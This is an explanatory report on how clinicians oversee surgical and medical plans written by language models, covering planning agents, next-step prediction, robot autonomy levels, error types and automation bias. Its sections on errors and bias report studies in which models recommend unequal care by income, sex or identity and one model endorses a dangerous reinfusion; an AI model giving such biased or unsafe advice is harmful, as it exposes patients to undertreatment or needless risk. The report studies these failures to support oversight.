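# Human oversight of surgical and medical plans generated by language models

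## What is a language-model-generated medical plan, and where can a human intervene?

A language-model-generated medical plan is a proposed course of clinical action that a language model writes from information about a patient. Language models are computer programs trained to produce text, and the term includes vision-language models, which also take images or video as input. The plan can be a paragraph recommending an operation, a list of drug orders, a line of advice to a surgeon during a procedure, or a sequence of commands to a robot. As a safeguard, a clinician usually either approves the plan before it takes effect or watches while it is carried out.

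The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates which tokens are likely to follow the text so far, picks one, adds it and repeats. Training on a very large body of text makes the result fluent and often medically sound, but a likely sentence can still be false for a particular patient. If the notes omit a blood thinner, or mention it deep in a file too long for the model to take in, the model can produce preoperative orders that look complete but have no instruction about the drug. *SURGENT* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists limits on input length among the main reasons why general-purpose chatbots are poorly suited to surgery. Errors are also hard to spot from the wording, because a sentence with the wrong dose is just as fluent.

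Medical plans come in five kinds. A treatment recommendation is advice on whether to operate, give a drug, or wait. A surgical approach is a proposed way to perform an operation that has already been decided on, for instance through small incisions or one large one. Perioperative orders are instructions for fasting, antibiotics, blood thinners, pain relief, and monitoring around the time of the operation. Next-step advice is given during the operation and identifies the action that should follow. Robot commands tell a machine how to move. A robot command can affect the patient's tissue directly, whereas the other four kinds of plan ordinarily have no effect until somebody acts on them.

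### One gallbladder removal, from referral to recovery

Suppose a family doctor refers a patient with painful gallstones to a surgeon, and a language model drafts a plan at every stage of her care. The table covers her care through the operation, a cholecystectomy (gallbladder removal).

| Stage | Plan | Who can check it | Information and time | Can an error be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral and clinic | Treatment recommendation: operate, wait, or look for another cause | Family doctor, surgeon, patient | History, examination, blood tests, ultrasound; days to weeks | Usually, though delay can harm a patient with an infected gallbladder |
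| Planning the operation | Surgical approach: keyhole, robot-assisted or open | Surgeon, anaesthetist | Scans, earlier operations, general fitness; often days | Yes, until the first incision; a surgeon can still switch from keyhole to open surgery |
| Just before surgery | Perioperative orders | Anaesthetist, pharmacist, nurse | Drug list, allergies, kidney function; hours or minutes | Until someone gives the drug; after that, staff can only treat the effects |
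| Dissection | Next-step advice | Operating surgeon, assistant | Camera view and the feel of the tissue; minutes or seconds | Partly: the surgeon can stop, look again or call a colleague |
| Clipping and cutting | Next-step advice, or commands if a robot does the step | Operating surgeon | The same view; seconds | A clip sometimes; a cut duct needs repair |
| Recovery | Orders for pain relief, monitoring, discharge and follow-up | Nurse, surgeon, patient | Pulse, temperature, pain, blood tests; hours to days | Often, if someone notices; fewer people are looking once she is at home |

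Surgeons have less time to check a plan just as mistakes become harder to reverse. To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon must expose the cystic duct, the short tube that drains it, and the artery beside it, then clip and cut both. The main bile duct, which drains the liver, runs nearby, and cutting it by mistake causes an injury that may need a further operation. *SAP-Bench* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) annotated videos of 74 gallbladder removals. The critical stretch, from exposing the duct to freeing the gallbladder from the liver, lasted 22 minutes on average in one set of videos and 12 in the other. Each period of clipping lasted 32 seconds on average. A surgeon can always pause for longer than that, but will only do so if they see a reason to.

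In the clinic, a doctor can compare a recommendation with the original scan or ask the patient. During an operation, the surgeon and the model may be looking at the same camera picture, so a misleading view can mislead both. Surgical navigation, which tracks instruments and shows their position on the patient's scans, gives the surgeon a second source of information, provided the scans are accurately aligned with the patient's body (a step called registration).

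### In the loop, on the loop, open and closed

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an output before it takes effect. For example, nobody gives a drug until the doctor signs the order. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. Some machines use both arrangements in turn. An example is TSolution One, an orthopaedic robot reviewed in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024). Its software designs a procedure for the patient's anatomy, the surgeon reviews the design, and the robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool.

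An open-loop process carries out its instructions without measuring their effects. A closed-loop process measures the result of each action and uses it to choose the next, as when a pump adjusts a drug to the patient's blood pressure instead of delivering it at a fixed rate. A closed loop may or may not include a person. Pacemakers, for example, sense the heartbeat and act on it for years with no clinician involved, as Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal point out in *Surgery 4.0* (2026).

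A person who approves plans may show automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong. This can lead to overreliance, in which the person accepts wrong advice and makes a worse decision than they would have made alone. The opposite fault is underreliance, in which the person rejects correct advice that would have fixed a wrong decision. A person on the loop, who watches the system as it acts, has to notice a problem and then take control, and the handover takes time. Engineers can add a gate, a software check that an action must pass before the machine carries it out. A gate can stop a robot's movement faster than a person could.

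### How a planning agent builds a plan

SURGENT, a research system from East China Normal University and its partners, generates, scores and discards candidate plans before a clinician sees anything. Its planner is a language model that builds a plan step by step and keeps more than one version as it goes, a method called beam search. With the published settings, the model first proposes five opening steps. A language-model evaluator scores each one, and the planner keeps the best two. The model then proposes five continuations of each, and the planner keeps the two highest scorers out of ten. After a third round, the planner returns the best plan. By then the evaluator has scored 25 candidates.

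The score runs from 0 to 1 and adds up five criteria:

S(P) = task alignment (up to 0.30) + safety (up to 0.25) + logical order (up to 0.20) + operability (up to 0.15) + conciseness (up to 0.10)

Safety here includes sterile procedure and the control of bleeding and infection. Because the formula is a sum, strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another, and no single low score rules a plan out. A plan with no safety measures could score 0.75, while a safe plan whose steps were vague and out of order could score as little as 0.65.

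The planner then assigns the work to agents, each a language model with its own role and instructions. It picks one of five task agents (case analysis, surgical planning, safety monitoring, complication risk or rehabilitation) and the department agents that suit the patient, such as cardiovascular or orthopaedic. Each department agent searches the patient's records for the most relevant entry and looks for similar past cases. A laboratory agent picks out abnormal test results and, if there are many, keeps only those ranked most relevant. The task agent merges all this into a summary, which the planner checks for consistency, safety and completeness. A clinician then reviews and corrects the result.

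The clinician therefore becomes involved only after the software has selected which records and test results to pass on. A clinician who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice an omission and has to go back to the chart to find one.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on 530 anonymised hospital records. It scored 95.3% for adherence to surgical guidelines and 9.33 for the feasibility of its plans, though GPT-4o, another language model, rated feasibility by comparing each plan with a reference. The system did less well on warning tasks, with an early-warning sensitivity of 74.5% and a false-alarm rate of 33.2%, and it named 69.4% of the postoperative complications on the reference lists. When Shi and colleagues removed components one at a time, removing the department agents reduced performance most, cutting diagnostic coverage from 93.1% to 82.5%. They did not test the clinician's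 review this way, so there is no figure for how many faults that step would catch.

The whole process takes about 30 seconds. For use during an operation, the designers run the slow reasoning in advance and aim for the system to answer from live data within three seconds. The surgeon would then get an answer before anyone could check the reasoning behind it.

### Predicting the next step

During the operation, the plan can be a single action. In an earlier, smaller experiment, *Surgical Action Planning with Large Language Models* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had models predict which of five actions would come next in a gallbladder removal: suction, coagulation, dissection, tissue retraction or vessel clipping. The model received a list of the actions so far, the current video frame or a written caption of it, and background on the procedure and its safety rules. It returned three ranked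 actions with a reason for each.

The test set had 57 predictions from 15 operations. The best model's first guess was exactly right in 27 cases (47.4%). The abstract reports a gain of 19.3 percentage points from fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), but that measure counts a prediction as correct if the right action is among the top two guesses. On exact first guesses, the best fine-tuned model got one more case right than an untuned model that worked from captions.

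SAP-Bench is the larger test, with 1,152 predictions and seven models from 2024 and 2025. The highest rates of exactly correct first guesses were 36.8% on one video collection, CholecT50, and 59.2% on the other, HeiChole. By Xu and colleagues' counts, dissection makes up 41% of the action clips in CholecT50 and 60% in HeiChole, so a program that always answered "dissection" would do about as well as the best model. Newer models may do better, but they would need to beat that baseline before their advice could be useful to a surgeon.

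Xu and colleagues also report a relaxed score, which accepts a guess if it matches either of the next two actions, reasoning that surgeons can safely reorder some steps. Under this score, the best first-guess result on CholecT50 rises from 36.8% to 69.2%. The relaxed score is unsuitable for oversight because it can count a dangerous suggestion as correct. If the surgeon in the video continued dissecting and then clipped, "clip now" would be marked correct, even though clipping before the anatomy is clear is a mistake a reviewer should stop.

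The relaxed score reflects a real difficulty, because surgeons disagree about the next step. Two board-certified surgeons named their preferred action at 64 moments in the videos. GPT-4o's first guess matched one surgeon's choice about 38% of the time and at least one of the two surgeons' choices about 59% of the time. A guess that differs from the video is therefore not always wrong. Advice that matches may still be unsafe, because the label "dissection" doesn't specify where to cut.

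Some agents plan the use of software instead. *Surgical AI Copilot* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one for operations on the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain; *SurgicalVLM-Agent* (2025) is an earlier version. The surgeon asks a question, and the agent chooses which tools to run. These tools can outline the tumour on a scan, label anatomy in the camera view, lay the scan over the live picture, or track instruments. A misplaced overlay could still lead the surgeon to operate in the wrong place, even though the plan itself doesn't move any instruments.

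### Levels of robot autonomy

Researchers rate the autonomy of machines that move surgical instruments on a scale borrowed from self-driving vehicles. Lee and colleagues applied a five-level version to the 49 surgical robots they found in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records up to December 2023.

| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci |
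| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 | TSolution One |
| 4, high autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with minimal human involvement | 0 | None |
| 5, full autonomy | Operates with no human involvement | 0 | None |

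The three robots at level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review that uses the same scale, gives suturing as an example of level 3, but none of these three robots performs suturing. Lee and colleagues found that manufacturers control the risk at levels 2 and 3 by having the surgeon review and decide what the robot should do. Only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at level 3, had accompanying data from clinical testing.

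Other specialists read the scale differently. Gumbs and colleagues put robotic bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery, because the machine, not the surgeon's hand, alters the tissue. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a scale that starts at level 0, for no autonomy, and an older scheme from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body. The older scheme makes the disagreement easier to see because it is based on who performs each of four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. In bone milling, the software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors, whatever level the procedure is assigned.

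The four functions also show that a robot's level does not indicate whether a language model wrote the plan. A surgeon at the console of a level 1 robot could be following such a plan, and the robot would still be at level 1.

### What is in use in late 2026

Surgeons still control operations in hospitals, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026). This is true of new products such as Medtronic's Hugo system, which a surgeon operates from a console. In November, Medtronic (2026) announced that Hugo had been cleared in the US for general surgery, including gallbladder removal. Treatment recommendations from language models can reach the clinic without the hospital installing any planning system, because patients and practitioners can already query general-purpose models through a browser, as Shi and colleagues note.

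Purpose-built surgical planners are at an earlier stage. The published results for SURGENT, next-step prediction and Surgical AI Copilot come from stored records, videos and datasets. The review *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) concludes that AI has had limited effect on surgery so far because developers train their models on too few cases, often only dozens. It describes one product already in use, Touch Surgery, which labels the video of an operation and emails it to the surgeon five minutes after the operation ends.

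Robots that choose their own movements remain in the laboratory. SRT-H, from Johns Hopkins University, completed a 17-step phase of gallbladder removal by itself in all eight attempts, as HuffPost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο* ("Artificial intelligence in the operating room") reported. It worked on animal tissue outside a living body. An earlier robot, STAR, operated on the intestine of a live pig in 2022. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients. Bone-milling robots do treat patients, but they follow a programmed sequence rather than a learned one.

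The FDA is still deciding how to evaluate surgical robots. Its draft guidance of September 2026 covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner but excludes autonomous ones, according to an insurer's summary, Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*. The agency scheduled a public workshop on autonomous devices for 2–3 December 2026. In its notice, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), it invites manufacturers, clinicians and patients to describe their experience with the devices and help it weigh benefits against risks.

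## What errors and biases do these plans contain?

Plans written by language models can contradict the patient's record, leave out something important, misapply a guideline or include an invented fact. A plan can also follow logically from a false premise, and a model can treat groups of patients differently. The table gives a made-up surgical example of each error and what a reviewer would need in order to notice it.

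| Error | Surgical example | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of the record | The chart lists a penicillin allergy and the plan orders a penicillin | The chart |
| Omission | The orders for a patient who takes insulin don't mention it | The chart, and a list of what the orders should cover |
| Misapplied guideline | The plan follows the antibiotic rule for a short operation, but this one will take six hours | The guideline and the details of the operation |
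| Invented fact | The plan relies on a normal bile duct scan that nobody performed | The original scan or its report |
| Sound reasoning from a false premise | A scan report names the wrong vertebra, and the plan makes a good case for operating there | The scan itself, or a fresh examination |
| Unequal treatment | The plan gives a woman weaker pain relief than a man would get after the same operation | The plan for the same patient with only the sex changed |

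A reviewer who reads only the plan would not reliably find any of these errors. Checking the plan against the chart may also miss a false premise, because the mistake may have started in the chart. A technically accurate answer can still be wrong for the patient if the medication list is out of date or the input confuses a suspected diagnosis with a confirmed one (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*).

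### Omissions and wrong actions

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in medical advice from language models. Their benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. The cases cover ten specialties, none of them surgical. Each case has ten variants that change a detail without changing the right advice.

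For each case, the researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or referring the patient, for a total of 4,249 actions. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 (the doctor should avoid it) to 9 (the doctor should take it). Leaving out a high-rated action is an omission, and recommending a low-rated one is a wrong action. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians gave it the most serious rating. A language model then compared each answer with the list, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another.

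The main analysis covered 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature or guidelines before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems, with the clinical tools having the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was safer than inaction. All the models did worse on variants of the cases, even though the changed details had no bearing on the right advice.

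The share of omissions may be somewhat inflated. Wu and colleagues describe their automated grader as very strict, because it often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model or a doctor might not see as part of the question. General-purpose models also improved when the instructions asked for a complete answer, so some omissions came from how the researchers worded the question. The percentages don't apply to surgery, since the cases were outpatient questions, generally of low urgency. But a missing line can also matter in a list of perioperative orders, and a reviewer who checks only what is written won't find it.

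Wrong actions can also be difficult to spot. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer immunotherapy. Her skin turned blue and her blood pressure became unstable. She wanted to continue treatment, and her doctor asked whether she could. GPT-5.5 recommended canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with the next infusion, on the grounds that she had no alternatives and wished to continue. It added sensible precautions that made this dangerous recommendation look careful: preventive drugs, a slower drip, checks every 15 minutes and a warning about a worse reaction.

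*Evaluating the Performance of State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* compared answers from GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with the World Health Organization's guidelines on preventing surgical infections. These models, which are now old, did well at avoiding invented facts but worse on completeness. Their recommendations were also more accurate than the reasons they gave for them, with average scores of 4.03 and 3.74, so a surgeon who checked only the reasons could reject some good advice.

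### Errors despite the right guideline

A language model can make risky prescribing recommendations even when it is given the relevant guideline. Andrews and colleagues tested this in 2026 with antibiotic prophylaxis, the antibiotics that patients receive around the time of an operation to prevent infection. They gave a model published guidelines and 20 simulated surgical cases, and local clinicians checked its recommendations. Two of the 20 cases contained clinically significant prescribing risks, according to Barone and colleagues.

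An unnamed language model left out a drug to cover anaerobic bacteria, which live without oxygen, and failed to recommend another dose during a long operation, according to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site. Its doses were always correct, but its advice on timing was accurate only 70% of the time and its citations only 45% of the time. Poor citations make oversight harder because a clinician who tries to verify the advice may end up at the wrong passage.

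Both prescribing errors were omissions caused by a failure to apply a rule to the case at hand. A guideline can state that a long operation needs a second dose, but the model still has to identify the operation as long and add the dose to the orders. EMJ's *Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Promise but Safety Gaps Remain* reported that a chatbot restricted to one hospital's antibiotic guidelines also made clinically relevant errors.

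Twenty cases are too few to give a reliable error rate. The 95% confidence interval for two cases out of 20 runs from about 1% to 32%. Human prescribers also depart from the guidelines. Among 119,000 adults who had surgery at 37 US institutions, care departed from at least one antibiotic recommendation in 26% of cases, according to NEJM Clinician. The choice of drug departed from the guideline in 13% of cases and redosing in 5%. These figures count every departure, while Andrews and colleagues counted only clinically significant risks, so comparing them doesn't show whether the model did better or worse than the doctors.

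Following a guideline may not be enough to treat a complicated infection. *AI-Generated Antibiotic Therapies for Acute Periprosthetic Joint Infections with Implant Retention* compared ChatGPT 5's antibiotic plans for infected joint replacements with expert consensus, using invented patients. It concluded that the model could help with uncomplicated infections caused by a single organism when specialists were not immediately available, but did not extend that conclusion to complex cases or infections with several organisms.

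### Good reasoning and worse recommendations

A plan can also go wrong while its reasoning looks better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in spine surgery in *Diagnosing Hallucination Risk in AI Surgical Decision-Support*. They tested three pairs of models on 30 cases from a hospital in Shenzhen, covering worn discs and joints, deformity, injury, infection and tumours. Each pair had a standard version and one that reasons before answering: DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-beta with and without its "Think" mode, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking.

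Each case had two rounds. In the first, the model received the patient's complaint, history and examination findings and had to list possible diagnoses and propose tests. In the second, it received the test results and written scan reports and had to update the diagnosis and propose treatment, including the surgical approach, the levels of the spine to operate on and the implants.

Three spine surgeons marked the answers. Each round was worth 50 points:

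- Round one: 15 for diagnosis, 30 for the proposed tests and 5 for clarity.
- Round two: 15 for diagnosis, 30 for treatment and 5 for clarity.

Reasoning across both rounds had a separate mark out of 60. Only 5 of the 30 treatment points were for weighing potential harm and preferring safer alternatives. A plan that lost all 5 could still get 45 out of 50 for the round, so a high score can hide this weakness, as it can with SURGENT.

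DeepSeek-R1 scored highest over the two rounds, with 86.0 out of 100, and standard Grok-3-beta scored lowest, with 77.2. Reasoning did not always raise scores. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by more than seven points, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with extended thinking (80.8) than without it (81.6). Even DeepSeek-R1 scored only 72.3% for diagnostic precision.

Chen and colleagues then regrouped the marks into five measures, including recommendation quality and what they called rationality. Between the rounds, DeepSeek-R1's recommendation quality fell by 7.4%, to 81.0%, while its rationality rose by 2.0%, to 98.1%. Its readability and diagnosis scores also rose. A surgeon who judged the second answer by how well it was argued would have trusted it more, even though its advice was worse.

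An early mistake in a model's reasoning is dangerous because later steps build on it. Suppose a model attributes a patient's leg weakness to a slipped disc when the cause is an infection. It can then choose the right spinal level, approach and implant for a slipped disc, each step following logically from the last. A surgeon who checks only that logic will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the surgeon has to question the diagnosis, but a long, orderly explanation gives little reason to do so. Chen and colleagues add that clinicians may not have time to verify every step.

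Their numbers only partly support this, because round one graded the choice of tests and round two the choice of treatment. Recommendation scores may have dropped simply because treatment is harder to plan, and Chen and colleagues attribute the general decline in round two scores to harder tasks and more demanding criteria. Their rationality measure also included whether the model considered enough diagnoses and took account of treatment safety, so it covered more than how persuasive an answer sounds. They did not test whether surgeons missed the bad recommendations. The study does show that a high score for reasoning can accompany a weaker treatment plan.

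### Planning a route to a brain tumour

Newer models still produce surgical approaches that many surgeons would not accept. In *Feasibility of Large Language Models for Neurosurgical Approach Planning*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Tseng and Wang (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 59 brain tumour cases. Each case combined real MRI scans with an invented clinical summary. The models recommended an approach first from the text alone, and then again in the same conversation with the scans added.

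Twenty-two neurosurgeons, half of them trainees, rated the recommendations without knowing which model had produced them. They judged 76.7% of the text-based recommendations appropriate, meaning at least 4 on a five-point scale. When the models were also given the scans, this fell to 72.4%, mainly because Claude Sonnet 4.5's recommendations got worse. The models may have misread the images or changed a good first answer to a worse one, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

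The type of tumour affected the results more than the scans did. The surgeons found 87.4% of recommendations acceptable for pituitary tumours, where the approach is fairly standard, but only 56.5% for tumours within the brain tissue and close to its surface. A surgeon who relied on the overall success rate of about three-quarters would therefore be overconfident in the cases where the models do worst.

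The neurosurgeons disagreed with one another, as did the surgeons who chose next steps in gallbladder removals, so a low rating does not always mean a bad plan. Their agreement was 0.27 overall, 0.44 among specialists and 0.17 among trainees, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Trainees rated the plans lower than specialists did but were more likely to report that a recommendation had influenced their own choice (26.6% against 15.0%).

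### Changing only the patient's identity

Researchers look for bias by giving a model the same case several times and changing only who the patient is. The symptoms, examination and test results stay identical, while the description changes from, for example, a high-income patient to a low-income one. If the change has no medical relevance, the recommendation should stay the same. For any action, such as ordering a scan, the effect of an identity is:

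effect = share of cases in which the model recommends the action for that identity − share in which it does so for the reference version

Suppose a model recommends a scan in 300 of 1,000 cases in the reference version, and in 360 when the same patients are described as having a high income. Differences in illness can't explain this 6-percentage-point effect, because the medical facts are the same in both sets. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so researchers need many cases to separate a consistent effect from random variation.

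Omar and colleagues used this method in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models recommended advanced tests such as CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and advised no further testing more often for low-income patients.

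According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models also directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ more often towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessment for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other groups. All nine models showed these patterns, which neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines explained. Bias can therefore lead to too much care as well as too little, and an unnecessary invasive procedure exposes a patient to risk.

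Identity swaps show that two recommendations differ, but not which of them is right. Some differences are justified. For example, a patient with no home may need a different discharge plan after an operation because wound care and follow-up are harder to arrange. A swap also tests the effect of a label in a short case description, whereas a real record can indicate a patient's background through an address, an insurance type or the wording of a note.

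The evidence closest to surgery comes from neighbouring fields. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, examined the link between patient demographics and model recommendations in simulated gastroenterology clinics, which see many patients who may later need surgery. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested the Chinese models Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. Qwen suggested lower pain medication needs for women and higher transfer rates for uninsured patients. Almost all postoperative orders include pain relief, so the same bias could affect surgical patients. Neither study measured patient outcomes after surgery.

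A clinician who reviews one plan at a time is unlikely to notice bias between groups of patients. A modest dose of painkiller for a woman after gallbladder surgery can be defensible, and the bias becomes visible only when her plan is compared with those of men who have the same needs and receive more. The reviewer could run the case again with the sex changed, though a single pair of answers might differ by chance. Hospitals can also check for such patterns statistically across many patients' plans.

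### Would a better model make review unnecessary?

The spine study used models from early 2025 and the brain tumour study used later ones, but their tasks and scoring differ too much to show how far models have improved. NOHARM offers a fairer comparison because it tested every system on the same cases. The gap between severe error rates of 2.9% and 24.6% shows that the choice of system can greatly reduce severe errors.

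A newer model may still do badly on particular cases. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful omissions that does not focus on surgery, scores answers from 0 (no harm) to 4 (most harm). GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several questions, but on one about harm reduction it averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemini models each averaged 0.2. A hospital that relied on a model's average score could miss a weakness in the kind of case it treats most often.

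Wu and colleagues argue that better models can make the remaining errors more dangerous. Reviewers come to trust an accurate system, and an incomplete answer from a system they trust looks the same as a complete one. This is a plausible account of automation bias, but the study did not measure whether reviewers became worse at finding errors as errors became rarer.

A better model would make care less safe only if its rarer errors were very hard for reviewers to spot. Suppose a system makes severe errors in 24.6% of cases and a careful reviewer catches 90% of them, leaving an uncorrected error in about 2.5% of cases. A better system that makes such errors in 2.9% of cases would be slightly less safe if its reviewer caught none of them, but safer if its reviewer caught more than about 15%. The 90% catch rate is an assumption, and real reviewers may do much worse.

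That supports using better models, but it does not justify removing the reviewer. At a rate of 2.9%, 29 of every 1,000 plans that a hospital followed without checking would have the potential for severe harm. The types of error may also change as models improve. In NOHARM, omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker models than in stronger ones. If that pattern continues, a larger share of the severe errors in better models will be wrong actions, which reviewers can at least see in the text. Reviewers might still miss a wrong action when the precautions around it are reasonable, as in the melanoma case.

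Clinicians can also add useful actions that a model leaves out. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 US generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases each, some of them with help from GPT-5.4. Physicians did better with AI than without it, but they still scored below the leading models working alone, partly because they left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4. When the researchers added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the physicians' plans, the combined plans scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 as they had used it. The physicians had therefore included useful actions missing from the model's advice.

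## How often do clinicians catch wrong AI advice?

In the closest test to surgery so far, surgeons caught only 39.4% of the wrong suggestions they saw. Morais, Filicori and colleagues (2026), in *The surgeon in the loop*, showed 19 surgeons 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with mock overlays standing in for AI suggestions. The surgeons accepted 60.6% of the incorrect suggestions and 76.9% of the correct ones.

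No language model wrote these suggestions, but the task is close to judging next-step advice because both require the surgeon to compare a proposal with the camera view. The percentages are imprecise. If each surgeon judged each frame once, there were only 380 judgements, and one confusing frame could noticeably shift the rates.

Accepting a wrong suggestion is dangerous for the patient whatever the reason, but it is not always automation bias. A surgeon who would have misread the anatomy anyway may accept a wrong overlay because it matches their own mistake. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, trainee surgeons with five or six years of postgraduate experience identified the surface of the gallbladder correctly only 62% of the time without AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a stricter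 measure that counts only cases in which a person gave the right answer first and then switched to the system's wrong one. Researchers using this measure have to record an answer before they show the advice.

### How many errors survive review?

Suppose a system makes 1,000 suggestions during operations, 100 of them wrong, and surgeons accept them at the rates that Morais and colleagues found.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
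|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions | 692 | 208 | 900 |
| Wrong suggestions | 61 | 39 | 100 |
| Total | 753 | 247 | 1,000 |

Review lowers the share of wrong suggestions from 10% to 8.1% (61 of the 753 accepted). The surgeons also discard 208 correct suggestions, about 21% of all suggestions and more than five for every error they catch. The patient loses the benefit of a discarded correct suggestion only if the surgeon's own choice is worse.

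The same calculation works for any error rate:

share of accepted suggestions that are wrong = (p × w) ÷ (p × w + (1 − p) × c)

Here p is the share of suggestions that are wrong before review, w is the acceptance rate for wrong suggestions and c is the acceptance rate for correct ones. If 2% of suggestions are wrong, 1.6% of the accepted ones are wrong. If half are wrong, 44% of the accepted ones are wrong. When errors are uncommon, review at these acceptance rates lowers the share of wrong suggestions by only about a fifth.

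Acceptance rates depend on how well surgeons can tell good suggestions from bad and on how willing they are to accept suggestions in general. The sensitivity index, written d′, measures the first of these separately. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise. To calculate it, one converts each acceptance rate to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, and subtracts:

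d′ = z(0.769) − z(0.606) = 0.74 − 0.27 = 0.47

A d′ of 0 would mean surgeons accepted right and wrong suggestions equally often. At 0.47, a surgeon who saw one correct and one incorrect suggestion side by side would pick the correct one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. At a d′ of 2, the figure would be 92%. These conversions assume the surgeons' impressions of correct and incorrect suggestions follow two bell curves of equal width, which is a simplification.

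Telling surgeons with a d′ of only 0.47 to be more suspicious would not help much, because they would reject more correct suggestions along with the wrong ones. To catch 90% of the wrong suggestions, they would have to reject about 79% of the correct ones. They can do better only if something helps them distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones, such as another view of the anatomy or more time to examine it.

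### Why people accept wrong advice

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In a commission error, the person follows an incorrect recommendation, such as when a surgeon signs an order for the wrong antibiotic. In an omission error, the person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, such as when a surgeon fails to notice that the orders leave out insulin.

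Omissions by an AI can be as serious as incorrect advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, and the AI marked images instead of writing text. Still, the result suggests that a missing warning can mislead a reviewer. This matters for surgical plans because language models often leave things out.

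Automation bias may arise partly because accepting an answer saves effort. Surgeons rely on mental shortcuts to decide quickly under pressure, as the surgical society SAGES notes in its white paper *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, and accepting the software's answer can become another shortcut. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes people's preference for such shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. It adds that people may follow wrong advice because they trust the system's judgement more than their own.

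Earlier correct advice can create that belief. If a system's last 50 drug orders were right, checking the next one seems like a waste of time, and usually it is, so the reviewer may have stopped checking by the time an error comes. Drawing on research in aviation and nuclear power, *The digital scalpel* argues that people who trust a system enough become less able to detect and respond to its errors. The way advice is presented can also increase trust. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* points out that a probability shown to two decimal places may look more certain than the data justify.

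Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A surgeon who reads "keyhole removal" before opening the scan may look for reasons to depart from that plan instead of working out a plan from scratch. This could happen even if the surgeon doesn't particularly trust the software. Advice from people can have a similar effect. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The physicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

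*Stuck on Suggestions* notes that studies disagree on whether time pressure makes clinicians check less, and that the effect may depend on the task. The registry entry for a trial of ChatGPT advice, reproduced by MedPath, also lists fatigue and diffusion of responsibility (each person assuming that someone else will catch the mistake) among the reasons for running the trial. The trial did not test these factors separately.

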